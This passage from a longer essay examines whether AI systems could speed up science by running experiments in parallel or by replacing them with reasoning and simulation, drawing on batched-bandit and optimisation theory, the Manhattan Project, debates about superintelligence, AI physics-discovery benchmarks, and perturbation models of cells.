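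Running stages in parallel requires far fewer extra experiments if the next experiment depends only on the latest result, not the whole history, because many branches then share the same experiments. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, proved that a chain of k stages with m possible values at each stage takes at least (k − d)m + d tests in d rounds, and that this number is enough. Each round removed adds m − 1 tests. The table compares the two kinds of chain for six stages with ten outcomes.

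| Rounds | Experiments if only the latest result matters | Experiments if the whole history matters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 42 | 222 |
| 1 | 51 | 111,111 |

Both columns assume that the laboratory can list the possible outcomes in advance and can start a later experiment without the physical product of an earlier one. The second assumption often fails in biology. In CondenSeq, the protein-screening method with four to five weeks of dependent stages, the laboratory must make a virus before it can infect cells with it. The first assumption fails when an experiment has an outcome that nobody listed, and the laboratory must then go back to running experiments in sequence.

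If one of the ten outcomes is 80% likely, a laboratory can run the follow-up for that outcome alone, without waiting for the result. This saves a round four times out of five and wastes one experiment the rest of the time. Computer processors do the same when they start on the likelier branch of a program before they know whether it applies. Better predictions mean fewer wasted follow-ups, so this is one way a more capable AI system could reduce the number of rounds without changing the experiments. Guessing ahead becomes unreliable over long chains, though. With six stages and an 80% chance of guessing each of the first five outcomes correctly, all five guesses are right only about a third of the time.

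### When a few rounds are enough

Some problems fall between the screen and the chain. Early results help, but a laboratory that checks them only a few times can do nearly as well as one that checks after every experiment. The best-studied example is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A doctor has two treatments and T patients, doesn't know which treatment is better, and wants as many patients as possible to get the better one. The doctor's regret is the expected loss compared with giving everyone the better treatment. A doctor who sees each result before treating the next patient can keep the regret to around √T, however much or little the treatments differ, and no strategy can guarantee a better rate.

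Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked what happens if the doctor sees results only at the end of each batch, as in clinical trials. With M batches, they showed, the best guaranteed regret is about

$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

The exponent falls quickly towards one half as M increases. The table gives the regret for 10,000 patients without constant and logarithmic factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

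| Batches | Exponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 116 |
| A new decision after every patient | 1/2 | 100 |

Each batch has to be larger than the last. In a three-batch plan for 10,000 patients, the first batch has about 190 people, the second about 2,500 and the third the remaining 7,300. A small first batch is enough to reveal a large difference between the treatments, so few people get a much worse one. If the results are still close, a patient who gets the worse treatment loses little, so the doctor can use a larger batch to find out which is better.

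Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of treatments. They proved that about log log T batches are necessary and sufficient to come close to the √T rate. This number grows very slowly, from about four for 10,000 patients to about five for a billion. Using earlier results to choose the size of each batch makes almost no difference. But √T is the rate for the worst case, where the treatments are hard to tell apart. If one treatment is clearly better, a doctor who learns from every patient does much better than √T, and matching that performance takes closer to log T batches.

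These theorems assume a fixed list of treatments, independent results and success rates that stay the same over time. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025), the best treatment varies with the patient's characteristics, and batching again causes a fundamental loss in performance only when the number of batches is below a threshold on the order of log log T. The fixed list is harder to relax, because an early result in research often suggests a treatment that nobody had thought of.

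Choosing a good combination can also take surprisingly few rounds. Suppose a city wants to choose sites for 1,000 air-quality monitors from a million candidates, and can estimate by simulation how much information any set of sites would provide. Each monitor adds less when others are nearby. Mathematicians call a problem with such diminishing returns submodular. The standard "greedy" method adds the most useful site, recalculates and repeats, which takes 1,000 rounds. It guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value.

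Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (2018), found a method whose number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of sites. It evaluates many random sets of sites at once and keeps the best one if they do well. Otherwise, it discards every site that adds little to a random set. Diminishing returns make this fairly safe, because a site that adds little to a set adds no more once the set has grown. The method guarantees nearly a third of the best possible value if adding sites never lowers the value and the planner can evaluate a very large number of sets per round. Balkanski and Singer also proved that substantially fewer rounds cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best value.

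*Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time* (Ene and Nguyễn, 2018) raised the guarantee to just under 63%, with a number of rounds proportional to (ln n)/ε², where n is the number of sites and ε is the shortfall. For a million sites and a shortfall of ten percentage points, this expression is about 1,400, more than the greedy method's 1,000 rounds. The theorem describes how the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, so a planner with a problem of moderate size may gain nothing from it.

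### When extra tests hardly help

Suppose an engineer wants to find the settings that minimize the cost of a process, and a graph of cost against settings is bowl-shaped. Each test gives the cost and slope at one point. With one setting, this is a threshold search because the slope shows which side the minimum is on, and 999 simultaneous tests narrow the range a thousandfold. With 100 settings, even a grid of two values per setting has about 10³⁰ points.

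Gradient descent, the usual method for finding the lowest point of a surface, tests one point, moves downhill and tests again. It takes about 1/ε² rounds to get within ε of the minimum. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows that testing a huge number of points per round, such as d² or d³ for a surface with d settings, gives essentially no advantage for about the first √d rounds. The result holds for surfaces that may have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly.

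Their proof builds on a surface that Arkadi Nemirovski constructed in 1994. Its shape depends on a series of randomly chosen directions, and the engineer has to know them all to find the bottom. At any point, the slope reveals only the direction that dominates there. In a space with many dimensions, a point chosen blindly is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to a given hidden direction, so testing it reveals almost nothing about that direction. Nemirovski also gave each direction a slightly larger penalty than the one before, which puts them in a fixed order. However many points the engineer tests in a round, they reveal at most the next direction in the series. Nemirovski's construction establishes this for about d^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to about √d by adding a steep "wall" that hides the directions from most test points. In *Parallelization does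 not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, Balkanski (2018) set out to test whether the large gains from submodular problems carried over to this one, and reached much the same lower bound as Nemirovski before learning of his work.

Parallel tests do help if the engineer needs high precision. Bubeck and colleagues give a method that takes about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds. With d = 1 million settings and ε = 0.1, gradient descent needs around 100 rounds, which parallel tests would not reduce. With ε = 0.01, it needs around 10,000 rounds and the parallel method about 2,150 (ignoring constants and logarithms). This roughly fivefold gain is modest for so many tests. Nie, Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries*, prove similar limits for other ways of measuring distance between settings. But *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic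 Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) notes that limits on the number of rounds are much harder to prove than limits on the number of tests, and for most practical problems nobody has proved a limit on rounds.

Much of the difficulty comes from the kinks. *Sharp Lower Bounds for Parallel Log-Concave Sampling* (Dogariu, 2026) studies a task on smooth surfaces, drawing random samples from a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions. If the bell isn't too stretched, the number of rounds needed grows only with log d. In the simplest case, a normal distribution with a known centre, one round of d well-chosen slope measurements is enough to determine the whole shape, because the slope of the distribution's logarithm changes at a constant rate in every direction.

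So a problem is easy to run in parallel if a laboratory can list, before it has any results, a set of experiments that is short enough to run and certain to include the informative ones. In the bandit problem the list is the treatments, and early results only change how often to repeat each one. On Nemirovski's surface the next useful direction is one of astronomically many, and the previous results don't show which one. The twelve-round enzyme project from earlier could be either kind. A few large rounds might be enough if the biologist is adjusting known settings such as temperature and gene strength, but the twelve rounds may be unavoidable if every improvement exposes an obstacle in the cell that nobody knew to look for.

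The hard results describe worst cases, though, and assume that the engineer learns about the surface only by testing it. A scientist usually knows more, and a good theory of the process could point towards the hidden directions.

### Designing a large round

The most widely used way to investigate many questions in one round is the factorial design, in which the experimenter changes several factors at once and tests every combination. Suppose the biologist wants to know how enzyme yield depends on temperature, sugar and promoter strength. A promoter is the stretch of DNA that controls how actively a cell uses a gene. Testing each factor at two levels gives eight combinations. The yields below are invented.

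| Conditions | Weak promoter | Strong promoter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C, low sugar | 10 | 18 |
| 30 °C, high sugar | 12 | 20 |
| 37 °C, low sugar | 14 | 8 |
| 37 °C, high sugar | 16 | 10 |

A biologist who changes one factor at a time might start with 30 °C, low sugar and a weak promoter, for a yield of 10. Increasing the temperature to 37 °C raises the yield to 14, and adding sugar raises it to 16. Switching to the strong promoter then lowers it to 10, so the biologist goes back to the weak one and stops at 16. This takes three rounds and misses the best combination, which yields 20. The biologist would have found it by changing the factors in a different order, but couldn't have known which order to use.

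The factorial design takes eight cultures and one round. It shows that the strong promoter adds 8 at 30 °C and subtracts 6 at 37 °C, an effect that statisticians call an interaction. It also makes better use of each culture, because all eight contribute to the estimates for sugar, temperature and promoter. To find the effect of sugar, for example, the biologist compares the average of the four high-sugar cultures (14.5) with the average of the four low-sugar ones (12.5).

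The number of combinations doubles with every factor, so ten factors need 1,024 cultures and twenty need about a million. Experimenters therefore often run only a chosen fraction and assume that most interactions are negligible. The results can mislead if that assumption is wrong. A standard half-sized version of the example uses four cultures: 30 °C with high sugar and the weak promoter (yield 12), 30 °C with low sugar and the strong promoter (18), 37 °C with low sugar and the weak promoter (14), and 37 °C with high sugar and the strong promoter (10). The two high-sugar cultures average 11 and the two low-sugar ones 16. Sugar appears to reduce the yield by 5, although it really adds 2, because the design can't separate the effect of sugar from the interaction between temperature and promoter. A second round would expose the error, and experimenters often plan for one, running all the chosen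 combinations first and then a few experiments to check the conclusions.

Batch Bayesian optimization is a way of choosing the later rounds. A computer fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the result of each untried setting and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The program looks for settings that are promising, poorly understood or both. The top 100 would probably be close together and provide much the same information, so a common approach is to pick one setting, pretend that its result matches the prediction, update the model's uncertainty and then pick the next. This spreads out the batch, which the laboratory runs all at once. Several automated laboratories work this way.

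The closest theory suggests that a few rounds can be enough. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) considers an unknown function that is smooth in a precise sense, so that nearby settings have similar results. As with a fixed list of treatments, about log log T batches are enough to get near the best possible performance over T tests. But the number of tests can still rise steeply with the number of settings, and the guarantee depends on the smoothness assumptions being right. A reaction that fails abruptly above a certain temperature would violate them.

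### Paying for several paths at once

Parallel experiments cost more even where they would save time, because some turn out to be unnecessary. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force's research planners, Nelson (1959) concluded that developing several competing designs makes most sense when the technical advance is large, when it is very uncertain which design will turn out best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system. It also helps if early work removes much of the uncertainty, since the sponsor can then drop the weaker designs before they become expensive.

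Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out how large each round should be. In their basic model exactly one of N candidates is right, each test costs c and settles whether its candidate is the right one, and each round of waiting costs C. The designer starts with the most likely candidates and stops on finding the right one. The best number of batches is roughly

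$$\sqrt{\frac{2cN}{C}}$$

If 120 candidates are equally likely to be the one that works, each test costs $1,000 and each round of testing adds a delay that costs $20,000, the best plan is to test batches of 60, 40 and 20, stopping once the working candidate is found. This costs about $117,000 on average, including the delay, compared with $140,000 for testing all 120 at once and about $1.27 million for testing them one by one. If each round's delay cost $120,000 or more, which is the cost of testing every candidate, it would be cheapest to test them all at once.

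According to the formula, batches should be larger when tests are cheaper and smaller when tests are faster. Loch and colleagues give the pharmaceutical industry as an example of cheaper tests. When automated chemistry and screening made compounds much cheaper to test, companies went from testing 5 or 10 per round to testing hundreds or thousands. Carmakers moved to smaller batches in some of their work, because computer simulation gave them results almost immediately and they could learn from each one before trying the next. AI and robotics might make tests both cheaper and faster, in which case the best batch size could rise or fall.

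The model leaves out some of what a designer learns from a failed test. In the model, ruling out one candidate makes the others more likely but doesn't show which of them resemble the failed one, and knowing that would favour smaller batches. The published paper concludes that unreliable tests make parallel testing less attractive, although the 1999 working paper had stated the opposite. Loch and colleagues also found that testing becomes much cheaper if a product divides into modules that don't affect one another. Three independent parts with ten options each need only 30 tests, whereas there are 1,000 combinations if every part affects the others.

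The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a famous case of paying to develop several methods in parallel. By May 1942 its scientists had three candidate methods for separating uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, from ordinary uranium. Gaseous diffusion forced uranium gas through porous barriers, centrifuges spun it, and the electromagnetic method bent beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. A fourth option was to make plutonium, another possible bomb material, in a nuclear reactor. A review that month found no front runner and recommended taking all four to full production as fast as possible, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. According to the Nuclear Museum, the reviewers' instructions were to consider every approach regardless of cost.

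In the autumn the committee in charge considered putting all its money on the electromagnetic method, which was then ahead, but the chemist James Conant talked it out of this. In November, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge and took the other three methods straight to full scale. They were running several paths at once and also skipping what they could have learned from pilot plants. Full-scale plants cost more than the cheap prototypes Nelson had in mind. But the leaders feared that Germany might get the bomb first, so they considered delay very harmful, and in the model of Loch and colleagues a high enough cost of delay justifies testing everything at once.

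The project later added a fourth uranium method, liquid thermal diffusion, and by the spring of 1945 its plants at Oak Ridge were working in sequence. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment.

The bomb designs depended on a measurement that nobody could make until a reactor had produced plutonium. The simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, first intended to use it for both uranium and plutonium, while a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. In the spring of 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor, and measurements showed that it gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples physicists had previously made with a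 particle accelerator. In a gun, these neutrons would start the chain reaction too soon, blowing the pieces apart before they had fully come together.

More physicists could not have made that measurement happen much sooner, because it needed plutonium from a working reactor. But the laboratory could prepare for a bad result. Its implosion group had started in 1943, so when the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944, it already had an alternative to expand. It tested an implosion bomb a year later.

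## Can reasoning or simulation replace physical tests?

Los Alamos tested its implosion bomb before using it, but its physicists were so sure of the gun-type uranium bomb that they never exploded one before the attack on Hiroshima. They relied on calculations and tests of the separate parts instead of a full test, which would have used up scarce uranium. A much better reasoner might be able to skip many more tests.

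### The case for fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the boldest version of the argument that reasoning can replace physical tests in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see the stars flicker in a coded pattern, at about one bit per second. After a month and a half they have received one picture of about four million bits, and ten years later another begins. By the third picture, physicists understand the senders' universe so well that the fourth adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

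The story also mentions a limit from information theory, which is that one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. So n bits can single out one of at most 2ⁿ equally likely theories. Suppose a theory of physics fits into a computer program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length, so 8,000 ideally informative bits would be enough to find the right one. A single webcam image can contain millions of bits, so the limit doesn't explain why physics took centuries to develop. But a bit only counts towards the 8,000 if its value depends on which theory is true.

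Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that waiting for results would slow even a civilization that thought a thousand times faster than ours, but argue that it could use the extra thinking to shorten the wait. The table applies their suggestions to the twelve-round enzyme project.

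| Substitute | Effect on the enzyme project |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing data | Removes rounds |
| Find a faster test that is about as reliable | Shortens the eight-day wait |
| Run many fast, unreliable tests at once | Shortens the wait, if the errors average out |
| Run one complicated experiment and untangle the results by thinking | Fits the questions of several rounds into one |
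| Build a device that runs experiments faster | Shortens the wait, once the device exists |
| Build something that works under any of the ten best guesses | Removes the rounds that would have chosen between the guesses |

Averaging unreliable tests can work very well if their errors are independent. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. But if the quick test uses a cell type that lacks the relevant gene, all 25 copies will be wrong together.

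As an example of a faster instrument, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI ordering a single bacterium that can make every drug the AI wants to test and that responds to radio signals, so the AI doesn't have to wait for technicians. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years using better equipment. This shows how much a project can gain by speeding up its slowest step. But sequencing is a favourable case, because a laboratory can read many pieces of DNA at the same time, and the project still took thirteen years.

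### Relativity, satellite clocks and space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity to show that a delayed test need not delay progress. They say eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data, by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919. Careful thinkers already knew it was right, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

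Einstein first calculated how much the sun should bend starlight in 1911, and his figure was about half the correct one. A German expedition went to Russia to check it at the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out first. Einstein corrected the figure in 1915 by completing general relativity, without any eclipse data. The successful eclipse test in 1919 therefore came eight years after his first calculation but less than four years after he completed the theory. His correction is good evidence that reasoning can find an error before an experiment does, although one of the best reasoners in history had the wrong figure for four years.

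The argument from Mercury is harder to make without hindsight. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity, and that astronomers explained it with an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. They had good reason to, because in 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. Le Verrier later used the same reasoning for Mercury, but Vulcan did not exist.

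Satellite clocks are an example of building something that works whether or not a theory is right. Relativity makes a GPS clock gain about 38 microseconds a day, enough to add about 11 kilometres of position error a day if uncorrected. Engineers gave a test satellite launched in 1977 a correction that they could turn on from the ground. They ran the clock without it for about 20 days, found that the gain was within 1% of the prediction, and then turned the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, but the actual arrangement was closer to one clock with a switch.

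So the engineers prepared for both possibilities, but they also took measurements. Preparing for both was easy because there were only two, and a small piece of electronics could switch between them. With more uncertainties the possibilities multiply, as they do for a laboratory that prepares for every result in advance.

Space probes are the third example. Nobody can repair a distant probe, so engineers think for a long time before launch and equip it with general-purpose instruments that they can control remotely. But they also test extensively on the ground. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly in space on its first attempt, although it had 344 points at which one failure could have ended the mission. Before launch, its sunshield had torn during a practice deployment, and fasteners had come loose when engineers shook the spacecraft to simulate launch. It took both careful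 design and physical tests on Earth to make trial flights unnecessary.

### When the data fit several theories

The physicist who blogs as titotal replied to the falling-apple argument in 2023. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but a webcam can't show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and the slightest breeze would hide that movement. The video only shows that things accelerate downwards. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. To someone who had only seen the video, both explanations would be simpler than an unseen object, the Earth, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple.

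More frames hardly help, because they repeat what the earlier ones showed. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but says it would still have needed the experiments.

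The two sides are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, and perhaps still rank it below Newton's theory. titotal argues that it would have no reason to believe general relativity. Thinking of the right theory early tells an experimenter what to measure and could save many rounds of experiments, but the experimenter still has to make the measurement.

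Einstein's success is also a selected example. People remember deductions that turned out to be right, so the famous ones are weak evidence of how often brilliant deductions succeed. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the nineteenth century, used the flow of heat to calculate that the Earth was between 20 and 400 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old, and his estimate was too low because his assumptions about the Earth's interior were wrong.

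*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test because it sets the problems in advance and counts the failures. It has 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In each, an AI agent places particles, chooses when to measure them, receives noisy data on their paths and then designs the next round. The agent passes if its law predicts new paths accurately and its explanation closely matches an expert's. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36% of worlds within five attempts. Its equations often fitted the data while its explanation of what produced the data was wrong.

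With two, four or eight rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus. But its explanations hardly improved after four rounds, and Opus overtook it at sixteen. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one world the force changed over time, and an agent missed this because it measured at too few moments. The hardest worlds had hidden particles or extra dimensions.

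Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, went further and didn't tell their agents there was anything to discover. The agents could move balls and boxes around a simulated room and build their own instruments. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics was altered. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), while eleven other models never did. When the researchers told Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. When they stopped it from building instruments, the rate fell to 4.8%, or two runs. The numbers are small, but they fit titotal's point about Cavendish.

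These scores will soon be out of date. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a similar experiment with five virtual worlds and reports a sharp improvement over six months, though the improvement varied a lot between fields. Zahavy makes the stronger claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap from a surprising observation to a new explanatory principle. Astra's seven successes are hard to reconcile with this claim, though inventing general relativity took a much bigger leap.

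Tests of whether AI can rediscover known physics have so far gone badly. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang (2026) describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on material from before 1900. Given the experimental facts that led to quantum theory, the model once suggested, nearly correctly, that light breaks up into many separate pulses, but it mostly failed. This is weak evidence about today's leading models, which train on far more text than survives from before 1900. Zhang also describes an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

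### Systems that amplify small errors

In chaotic systems, one of the five limits on Amodei's list, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even the correct theory doesn't allow a long-range forecast. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. The number of predictable bounces is therefore roughly

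$$n = \frac{\log(\text{size of a disk} / \text{initial uncertainty})}{\log 5}$$

If the initial uncertainty is the size of an atom, it grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring five times more precisely extends the prediction by only one bounce. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that this limits any intelligence, however great. One of their examples is the weather, where detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

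*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that humans can't plan either. People often control what they can't predict. For example, a double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically, but shaking its support fast enough makes it stand upright. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things.

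The reply works well for machines, whose designers can usually avoid chaos. It works less well when the unpredictable system is what someone wants to change, such as a storm or an opponent (discussed in a later section). Unless a fixed method like the shaking is available, the controller also has to keep measuring and correcting the system, which it can do only as fast as the system moves.

### From a likely hypothesis to a working device

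A physicist can act on a theory that is 95% likely to be true, for example by testing it next. But an engineer's device may work only if twenty such assumptions are all true. If they are independent and each is 95% likely, the device has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of working the first time. For a 90% chance, each assumption would have to be about 99.5% likely.

Engineers can improve these odds by making a design less sensitive to their mistakes. The uranium gun is an extreme case. Less than one kilogram of its roughly 64 kilograms of uranium underwent fission, but the design depended on little more than bringing two pieces together quickly, so the laboratory could skip the test. Implosion used its material much more efficiently, but only if all the explosives went off at almost the same instant.

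This suggests that an AI system could often build an adequate device without a full test if the design allowed generous safety margins. This would be harder if the device had to perform close to the physical limit or had many parts that nobody had used before. How much testing the system could skip would depend on the device's purpose as well as the system's intelligence.

### What a simulation needs

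A simulation replaces the physical system with a calculation, so researchers can test a design without building it. This requires either the equations that govern the system or enough data to learn its behaviour. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades, so its speed depends on that earlier laboratory work.

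Even when the equations are known, the calculation may take too long to be practical. Simulations of moving atoms advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. A good graphics chip can simulate about one microsecond of a small protein's motion per day, so a full second would take about 2,700 years. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because each step starts from the result of the last. For a process like this, the simulation needs a much longer sequence of dependent steps than the experiment it replaces.

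Finally, somebody has to compare the simulation with the physical system. The difference between what the simulation predicts and what the system does is called the simulation gap. Even if the gap is small for ordinary designs, it may be large for the design a search ranks best, because the search will favour designs whose performance the simulation overestimates.

Suppose a machine has 100 stages in a row, and each can use part A or part B. Part A passes on everything it receives, and part B passes on 98.5%. The simulator underestimates A by 1% and overestimates B by 1%, giving 99% for A and about 99.5% for B. The table shows the share of the input that reaches the end of the machine.

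| Design | Simulated output | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 47% | 47% |
| All A | 37% | 100% |
| All B | 60% | 22% |

When an engineer checks the simulator on a mixed design, its prediction is almost exactly right because the errors cancel. But a search for the best design chooses B a hundred times, so the errors add up. The result is the worst possible machine, which produces less than half its predicted output. A more powerful search would only find the all-B design sooner.

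One physical test of the all-B machine would expose the problem. The engineer could then correct the simulator, search again and test the new best design, with each repetition taking another round. A good simulator reduces the number of rounds, but it can't safely eliminate them if the best designs are unlike anything in its validation data.

### Nuclear weapons and aircraft

The United States has the longest experience of replacing a test it no longer carries out. It held the last of its 1,054 nuclear tests in September 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories have used simulations to judge whether ageing warheads still work, and have checked the simulations against old test data and new experiments. The new experiments include more than 30 in which explosives compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction.

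The laboratories also found a faster test of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Plutonium's own radioactivity damages it over decades. Scientists mixed in plutonium-238, which decays much faster than the usual isotope, to produce samples that aged by many years in a single year. In 2006 an independent panel concluded that the plutonium cores of most US weapon types would last at least a century.

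These simulations mostly concern designs close to ones that the laboratories have exploded. Simulations were less reliable in the less familiar conditions of the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers to compress tiny capsules of hydrogen until they fuse. They had suggested that the facility could achieve ignition by 2012, but by the end of that year its best shots had released only a few thousand joules of fusion energy. Although the laboratory had decades of experience, huge computers and a good knowledge of the basic physics, it needed another decade of experiments and redesign before a shot in December 2022 released 3.15 million joules, more than the 2.05 million in the laser pulse.

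Aircraft designers know their equations even better, but turbulence makes them hard to solve. The computation needed to simulate every eddy grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly a flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity. Increasing this number tenfold makes the calculation about a thousand times bigger, and an airliner's wing has a Reynolds number in the tens of millions. Engineers therefore approximate the smaller eddies with formulas adjusted to match experiments. These formulas work well in cruising flight and less well near a stall, when the air separates from the wing.

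Even with these approximations, simulation let Boeing test far fewer wing designs in wind tunnels. It tested 77 for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. But simulation didn't replace the flight tests for proving that the whole aircraft was safe, and the 787 spent 20 months in flight testing before regulators approved it.

### Robots trained in simulation

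Robots gain more from simulation because they learn by trial and error, and a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, each faster than real time. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand completed 60% of trials that needed 15 face turns, but only 20% of those that needed 26.

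OpenAI reduced the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying the simulated friction, weights and sizes, so that its robot hand learned to cope with many possible worlds, one of which might resemble the real one. This is another case of building something that works whichever hypothesis is true. This approach tends to fail if the real world differs in a way the designers didn't think to vary.

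Researchers can also measure the gap between simulation and reality and correct for it. For a racing drone called Swift, a team at the University of Zurich recorded a small amount of real flight data and used it to adjust the simulator. Training then took less than an hour, and in races reported in 2023 Swift won 15 of 25 against three human champions. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, also controlled by a neural network, beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. That same year, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia applied the same kind of correction to a humanoid robot. They ran skills learned in simulation on the real robot, recorded where its movements differed from the simulated ones, trained a model of the difference and used it to retrain the skills.

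Handling objects is harder, because friction and soft materials are difficult to simulate. In March 2025 Nvidia reported that it had generated 780,000 simulated examples of robot movements in 11 hours, equivalent to nine months of continuous human demonstrations. These supplemented real examples rather than replacing them, and the combination improved its robot model's performance by 40% compared with using the real examples alone.

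### Models of cells

Nobody can write down equations for a whole human cell, so a model of one has to be trained on experimental data. To collect this data, biologists switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. If a model could predict the result, a laboratory could skip an experiment that takes days or weeks.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested whether seven deep learning models could predict the effects of altering gene activity. In one dataset, experimenters had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. For comparison, the researchers added the effects of the two single genes in each pair.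 Every model had a substantially larger error than this sum. Addition can't identify pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum, but the models were no better at finding these pairs than a rule that always predicts no change.

None of the models that could also predict the effects of altering genes that were not altered in their training data consistently beat the average of the training results or a simple linear model. The best method was a linear model first trained on the same kind of experiment in another cell line. Data from cells whose genes had been altered were more useful than data from millions of undisturbed cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but *Systema* found that simple averages performed comparably to leading models across ten datasets.

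The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, runs an annual competition on the problem. In 2025, entrants' models had to predict the effects of silencing genes in human stem cells, after training on data from silencing other genes in the same cells. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, models got better at identifying which genes respond, but almost all were worse than a simple baseline at predicting the size of the response across all genes. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task, which uses six cell lines with no examples of disturbed cells in the models' training data. This task is also closer to what biologists need, because many important cells, such as rare or diseased ones, are difficult to experiment on.

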